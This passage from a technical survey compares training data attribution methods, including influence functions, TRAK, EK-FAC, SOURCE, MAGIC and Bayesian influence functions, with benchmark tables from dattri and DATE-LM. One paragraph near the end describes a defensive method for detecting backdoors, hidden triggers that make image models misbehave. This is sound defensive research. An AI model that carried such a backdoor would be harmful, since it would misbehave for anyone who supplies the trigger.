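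The *dattri* library includes stored retrained models, so every method is tested the same way. Its benchmark covers influence functions with four solvers, gradient dot products and cosines, representer points, and TRAK. The small tests use 5,000 MNIST digits and either a logistic regression or a 110,000-parameter multilayer perceptron. The larger tests use a ResNet-9, a music transformer and a small language model, each with 5 to 13 million parameters.

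In the table, "strong" means much better than random, "some" means better than random, and "none" means about the same as random. Each cell gives the result for logistic regression, then for neural networks.

| Method | Leave-one-out | LDS | Mislabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, exact inverse | strong / none | strong / none | strong / none |
| Influence, conjugate gradients | strong / none | strong / some | strong / some |
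| Influence, LiSSA | strong / none | strong / some | strong / some |
| Influence, Arnoldi projection | some / none | some / none | strong / some |
| Gradient dot product | some / none | some / some | strong / some |
| Gradient cosine | some / none | some / some | none / none |
| Representer points | some / none | some / none | strong / some |
| TRAK | strong / none | strong / strong | strong / strong |

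No method predicted the results of leave-one-out retraining of a network. The iterative solvers had better linear datamodeling scores (LDS) than the exact inverse, perhaps because stopping a solver early adds damping.

TRAK's lead on networks depends on averaging over many models. With one model, it did worse than influence functions even on the logistic regression, and its best result on the perceptron used 50 models. In the larger LDS tests, influence functions ran out of time or memory, so their accuracy wasn't measured. The benchmark also leaves out EK-FAC. In the LoRIF experiments on GPT-2, EK-FAC had a higher LDS than either gradient surrogate but took far longer.

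None of the benchmarks cited here compares a logistic regression fitted to embeddings with damped scores for the whole network. The nearest substitute in *dattri* is representer points, which use last-layer embeddings but no inverse Hessian. On networks, they had lower LDS than conjugate gradients and LiSSA. When Park and colleagues tested embeddings in TRAK's formula, using all the layers also worked better. Both results suggest that embeddings lose accuracy, but neither measures how much a properly fitted regression would lose. A direct test using the stored models in *dattri* would take fairly little compute, because it would only require fitting the regression and computing its scores.

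### Language models: finding unsafe texts and altered facts

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan et al., 2025) tests attribution methods mainly on practical tasks because retraining a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive for most researchers.

One task measures how highly each method ranks fewer than 100 unsafe examples mixed into 10,000 harmless conversations. A harder version adds safe refusals of unsafe requests, which look similar to the unsafe examples. Another task tests whether each method can find the training texts that support a fact. The researchers replaced some names in these texts with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that matching words would not be enough to find them.

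The table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B. The first two columns show the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, and the last shows the share of supporting texts that appear in the top 50.

| Method | Unsafe texts | Unsafe texts, with refusals added | Altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | – | – | 0.236 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.552 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.465 |
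| Gradient cosine | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.584 |
| LESS (cosine of projected gradients) | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.573 |
| DataInf | 0.552 | 0.304 | 0.475 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | 0.485 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 | – |

Embedding similarity found unsafe texts better than any gradient method, and the safety classifier was better still. This shows that measuring how similar texts are can be more useful for a task than estimating what retraining would do. The result doesn't validate the logistic regression strategy, because embedding similarity is not a fitted surrogate.

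In all three tests, dividing by the gradients' lengths improved on the plain dot product by 0.12 to 0.21, while EK-FAC's curvature correction improved on it by only 0.02 to 0.06. On facts, however, EK-FAC usually ranked its first correct text higher than the other methods did.

Jiao and colleagues left EK-FAC and DataInf out of their tests on an 8-billion-parameter model because the methods did not scale to it. Grosse and colleagues had run EK-FAC on a much larger model, so the obstacle for EK-FAC is the implementation and available hardware rather than the method.

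*DATE-LM* also reports compute for selecting fine-tuning data. Embedding similarity required 6 times as much as random selection, and gradient cosine and LESS each required 11 times as much. After fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on the selected data, neither gradient cosine nor LESS beat the average of three random selections on any of three tasks. Embedding similarity beat that average on two tasks, by one point or less.

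### Recovering grammar and facts from pretraining data

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more controlled, three-step test with GPT-2-type models that they trained from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

1. **Isolate a property.** The researchers search the training corpus for every sentence with a certain grammatical construction, or every sentence that could teach a certain fact, and set those sentences aside.
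2. **Verify where the model learned it.** They train one model on the full corpus and another without those sentences. They keep a test question only if the full model prefers the correct sentence to every wrong alternative and the filtered model does not.
3. **Try to recover the sentences.** They rank training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on a wrong one, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

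For example, the correct sentence might be "The boy hurt himself" and the wrong one "The boy hurt herself". Subtracting one influence from the other removes much of what the sentences share, such as vocabulary.

The verification worked better for grammar than for facts. At 5.6 billion tokens, filtering lowered accuracy on negative polarity items (words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation) from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For facts, filtering lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, and only 52 facts from the main corpus and 261 from a Wikipedia corpus passed the test.

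The researchers compared three methods, all with compressed gradients scaled to unit length. Gradient similarity uses no curvature, TrackStar estimates it from products of the compressed gradients, and K-FAC uses the factorisation described earlier. The table shows the highest precision in the top ten for the largest grammar model and the two fact models.

| Property | Best influence method | Precision | Keyword search (BM25) |
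|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantifier | K-FAC | up to 86% | lower |
| Word order in "which" questions | K-FAC | up to 51% | about the same |
| Negative polarity items | K-FAC | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | K-FAC | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, main corpus | TrackStar | up to 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | TrackStar | up to 26% | lower |

Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest, so curvature helped here even with gradients scaled to unit length. *DATE-LM* tested EK-FAC without this scaling, which may partly explain EK-FAC's modest results there.

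Keyword search found reflexives perfectly because subtracting the wrong sentence from the correct one leaves only the pronoun, and searching for that word is enough. The same subtraction makes keyword search worse on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the search returns sentences about France whether or not they mention Paris. Keyword search improved substantially when it ranked by the correct sentence alone.

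Many of the retrieved sentences that lacked the property were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it can help a model learn that a pronoun should match "boy". For Wikipedia facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Scaling gradients to unit length favoured very short texts, such as a line with just a city and a date.

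The precision figures therefore do not measure how accurately a method predicts retraining. The filtered model shows that the sentences mattered as a group, but not which ones mattered most, and some of the apparent errors may be real influences. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single random seed. They estimate that reproducing all the reported experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours.

### Following the training run: SOURCE

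All three strategies work from one set of final weights. Other methods follow the training run and estimate how an example's effect passes through the later steps. These methods don't need a convex loss or a finished model, but keeping track of all the steps is difficult.

SOURCE, from Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, divides training into a few segments and treats the average curvature and gradients as constant within each. It also averages over random batch orders. For a segment of K steps with learning rate η, a direction with curvature μ gets the weight

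(1 − e^(−ηKμ))/μ.

An effect from an earlier segment shrinks by the factor e^(−ηKμ) in that direction.

The SOURCE weight is close to 1/(μ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK), which is the link between training length and damping described in the section on damping. For 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, λ is 0.01. A direction with curvature 0.001 then gets a weight of 95 from SOURCE and 91 from damping. With curvature −0.01, the damped matrix has no inverse, but the SOURCE weight is 172, which is finite because training lasted a finite time.

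SOURCE can handle training in stages by using several segments. Suppose the second stage also has ηK = 100. Then 90% of a first-stage example's effect remains in directions where the second-stage curvature is 0.001, but less than 0.01% remains where it is 0.1.

SOURCE uses EK-FAC to approximate the curvature and needs a few saved checkpoints. Computation and memory use increase with the number of segments. In tests on regression, image classification and text classification, SOURCE was better than existing methods at predicting the effect of removing groups of examples and at finding examples whose removal would change a prediction. Its advantage was clearest for networks that had not converged or had been trained in several stages.

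### Differentiating the whole run: MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids SOURCE's approximations by differentiating backwards through every training step. It gives each training example a weight of 1 and treats the final value of f as a function of these weights. The negative of the derivative with respect to an example's weight estimates the effect of removing that example.

1. Compute the gradient of f at the final weights of the network.
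2. Load the network and the batch from the previous step.
3. Compute how the weights of the examples in that batch affected f through that step.
4. Carry the gradient back through the step and repeat until the start of training.
5. Add up each example's contributions.

The REPLAY algorithm reconstructs the intermediate states from a few saved ones, so memory grows logarithmically with the number of steps.

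MAGIC's predictions were almost exact when Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data. The LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where earlier methods reached about 0.25. It was 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with LoRA, where TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. The predicted losses also had the right magnitude. The predictions became less accurate when more data was removed, as expected of a first-order estimate.

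These LDS values are not comparable with the usual ones, because Ilyas and Engstrom retrain with the same initialisation and batch order. The target is therefore how one particular model would have turned out. Methods such as TRAK aim to predict the average over many random seeds, so any seed-specific effects they miss count as error here. In principle, averaging MAGIC over several seeds would also predict that average, but the computation would grow with the number of seeds.

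Like ordinary influence scores, MAGIC treats removal as a first-order change, yet it predicts the effect of removing 500 images at once very well. The first-order approximation can therefore be good for small removals, even in a neural network. Most of the error in ordinary influence scores comes from replacing the training run with an inverse curvature matrix computed at the end of it.

MAGIC requires that a small change in the data weights not change the derivative abruptly. Many standard training procedures don't meet this requirement and have to be modified. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps.

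MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each test example, which takes 3 to 5 times as long as training the model. On CIFAR-10, this took about 15 minutes on one A100 GPU. For a single test image, TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer than MAGIC, but their computation hardly grows with the number of test images. MAGIC therefore loses its speed advantage between 20 and 100 test images.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of backward passes, or replays. Because differentiation is linear, one replay can measure a weighted combination of many test examples. Their method, SPELL, chooses a limited number of combinations and estimates each test example's scores from them. The table gives the LDS for 500 test examples, again with fixed seeds.

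| Model and data | Removed | MAGIC, 500 replays | SPELL, 100 replays | SPELL, 50 replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.909 | 0.454 | 0.335 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.778 | 0.371 | 0.270 |
| GPT-2-style model, TinyStories | 1% | 0.995 | 0.545 | 0.393 |
| GPT-2-style model, TinyStories | 5% | 0.996 | 0.549 | 0.395 |

Using a fifth of the replays roughly halves the LDS. SPELL also needs an extra forward pass through training for each replay. A related method, MAGE, reconstructs the full table of scores more closely but has a lower LDS. With 100 replays on CIFAR-10, its reconstruction error was only 16%, but its LDS was 0.343. Test examples with large scores dominate the reconstruction error, whereas the LDS weights every test example equally.

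The near-perfect language model results come from fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, always starting from the same pretrained model, so they don't measure the effect of pretraining data.

### Sampling nearby models: the Bayesian influence function

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) avoids inverting the Hessian by sampling many slightly different versions of the trained network. A training example is helpful if its loss and the loss on a test example tend to rise and fall together across these versions.

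The samples come from a distribution proportional to

exp(−mR(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²),

where R is the average training loss, m is an effective number of examples, and γ keeps the samples close to the trained parameters θ̂. To draw them, one repeatedly takes a small gradient step on a random batch, pulls the parameters back towards θ̂ and adds random noise. At each sampled point, the network computes its loss on every training and test example of interest. The score is the covariance between the two losses.

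If the loss is roughly quadratic near a minimum, this covariance is approximately

(1/m) ∇fᵀ(H + (γ/m)I)⁻¹∇ℓ.

The leading term is therefore a damped influence score with λ = γ/m, and the covariance also includes higher-order effects. The damping can be very strong. The CIFAR-10 experiment used γ = 10,000 and m = 200, which gives λ = 50. At that level, the leading term is close to a gradient dot product except in the directions of highest curvature.

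On a ResNet-9 with two million parameters, the Bayesian scores predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better with little training data and slightly worse with more. Both did better than gradient dot products and single-model TRAK. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian scores. The paper's LDS formula correlates predictions and outcomes across test images within each subset, whereas the usual LDS correlates them across subsets for each test image. The comparison between methods still holds, but the values shouldn't be compared with LDS values reported elsewhere.

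The method did less well on a language model. On a fine-tuned Pythia-14M, its best LDS from a wide search over settings was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient dot products. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling.

The Bayesian method can be much faster for larger models because it doesn't fit a curvature matrix. With 400 training texts and 18 queries, it was up to a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models tested. Its computation grows with the number of samples times the number of texts, so its advantage shrinks for a large corpus. Kreer and colleagues did not check the large-model scores by retraining.

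### When rough scores are enough

Finding mislabelled data is a much easier test than predicting the effects of retraining. On *dattri*'s multilayer perceptron, no method could predict leave-one-out effects, but several found mislabelled digits almost perfectly. As in the ten-label example, even a poor estimate can pick out data that the model fits badly.

A method that finds mislabelled examples may still have a poor linear datamodeling score (LDS), and vice versa. Arnoldi projection and representer points found mislabelled examples in networks, but their LDS was no better than random. Gradient cosine had a better LDS than random but could not identify mislabelled examples, because that test ranks examples by their effect on themselves, and the cosine between an example's gradient and itself is always 1.

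Even the easier test, finding mislabelled images, is hard on some networks. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, only TRAK did clearly better than chance. Park and colleagues warn in *TRAK* that such tests may depend too much on the details of the task to support comparisons across settings.

Influence functions can also help detect unusual behaviour, where the scores only have to separate normal inputs from abnormal ones, not predict the results of retraining. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses the Bayesian method to look for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It checks whether the loss on a new input varies together with the losses on trusted examples. Across seven attacks on image models and four datasets, its average defence effectiveness score was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method.

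### The strategies side by side

The accuracy figures below come from different models and tests, so they do not rank the strategies.

| Strategy | What it predicts | Cost | Best measured accuracy | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on embeddings | Refitting the last layer | One pass over the data and a small inverse | No LDS for a fitted regression; embeddings in TRAK's formula reached 0.195 on QNLI | Misses what examples taught the earlier layers |
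| Linear model on gradients (TRAK) | Ranking of retrained outputs | Gradients for all examples, usually from many models | LDS 0.589 on QNLI with 100 models | Scores have the wrong scale |
| Damped Hessian | A small change near the trained model | A long iterative solve per test example | Correlation 0.86 with warm-start retraining, for the 100 top-scoring examples | Depends heavily on λ |
| Damped Gauss–Newton (EK-FAC, ASTRA) | The PBRF | One matrix fit and a gradient per training example; ASTRA adds hundreds of iterations | LDS about 0.6 for ASTRA, averaged over several models | Weak on single examples after a cold start |
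| Task-specific formula | A particular change or quantity, such as deleting an edge | Mostly that of its curvature matrix | Correlation up to 0.98 with retraining, for a linear graph model | May not carry over to another model or task |
| SOURCE | Average effect over random batch orders | Curvature and gradients at several checkpoints | Better than influence functions in its own tests | Curvature may change within a segment |
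| MAGIC | The same training run with different data | 3 to 5 training runs per test example | Fixed-seed LDS above 0.99 for fine-tuning | Too slow for many test examples; needs smooth training |
| Bayesian influence function | Average change among nearby models | Hundreds or thousands of passes over the scored examples | About equal to EK-FAC on CIFAR-10 | Poor sampling in language models |
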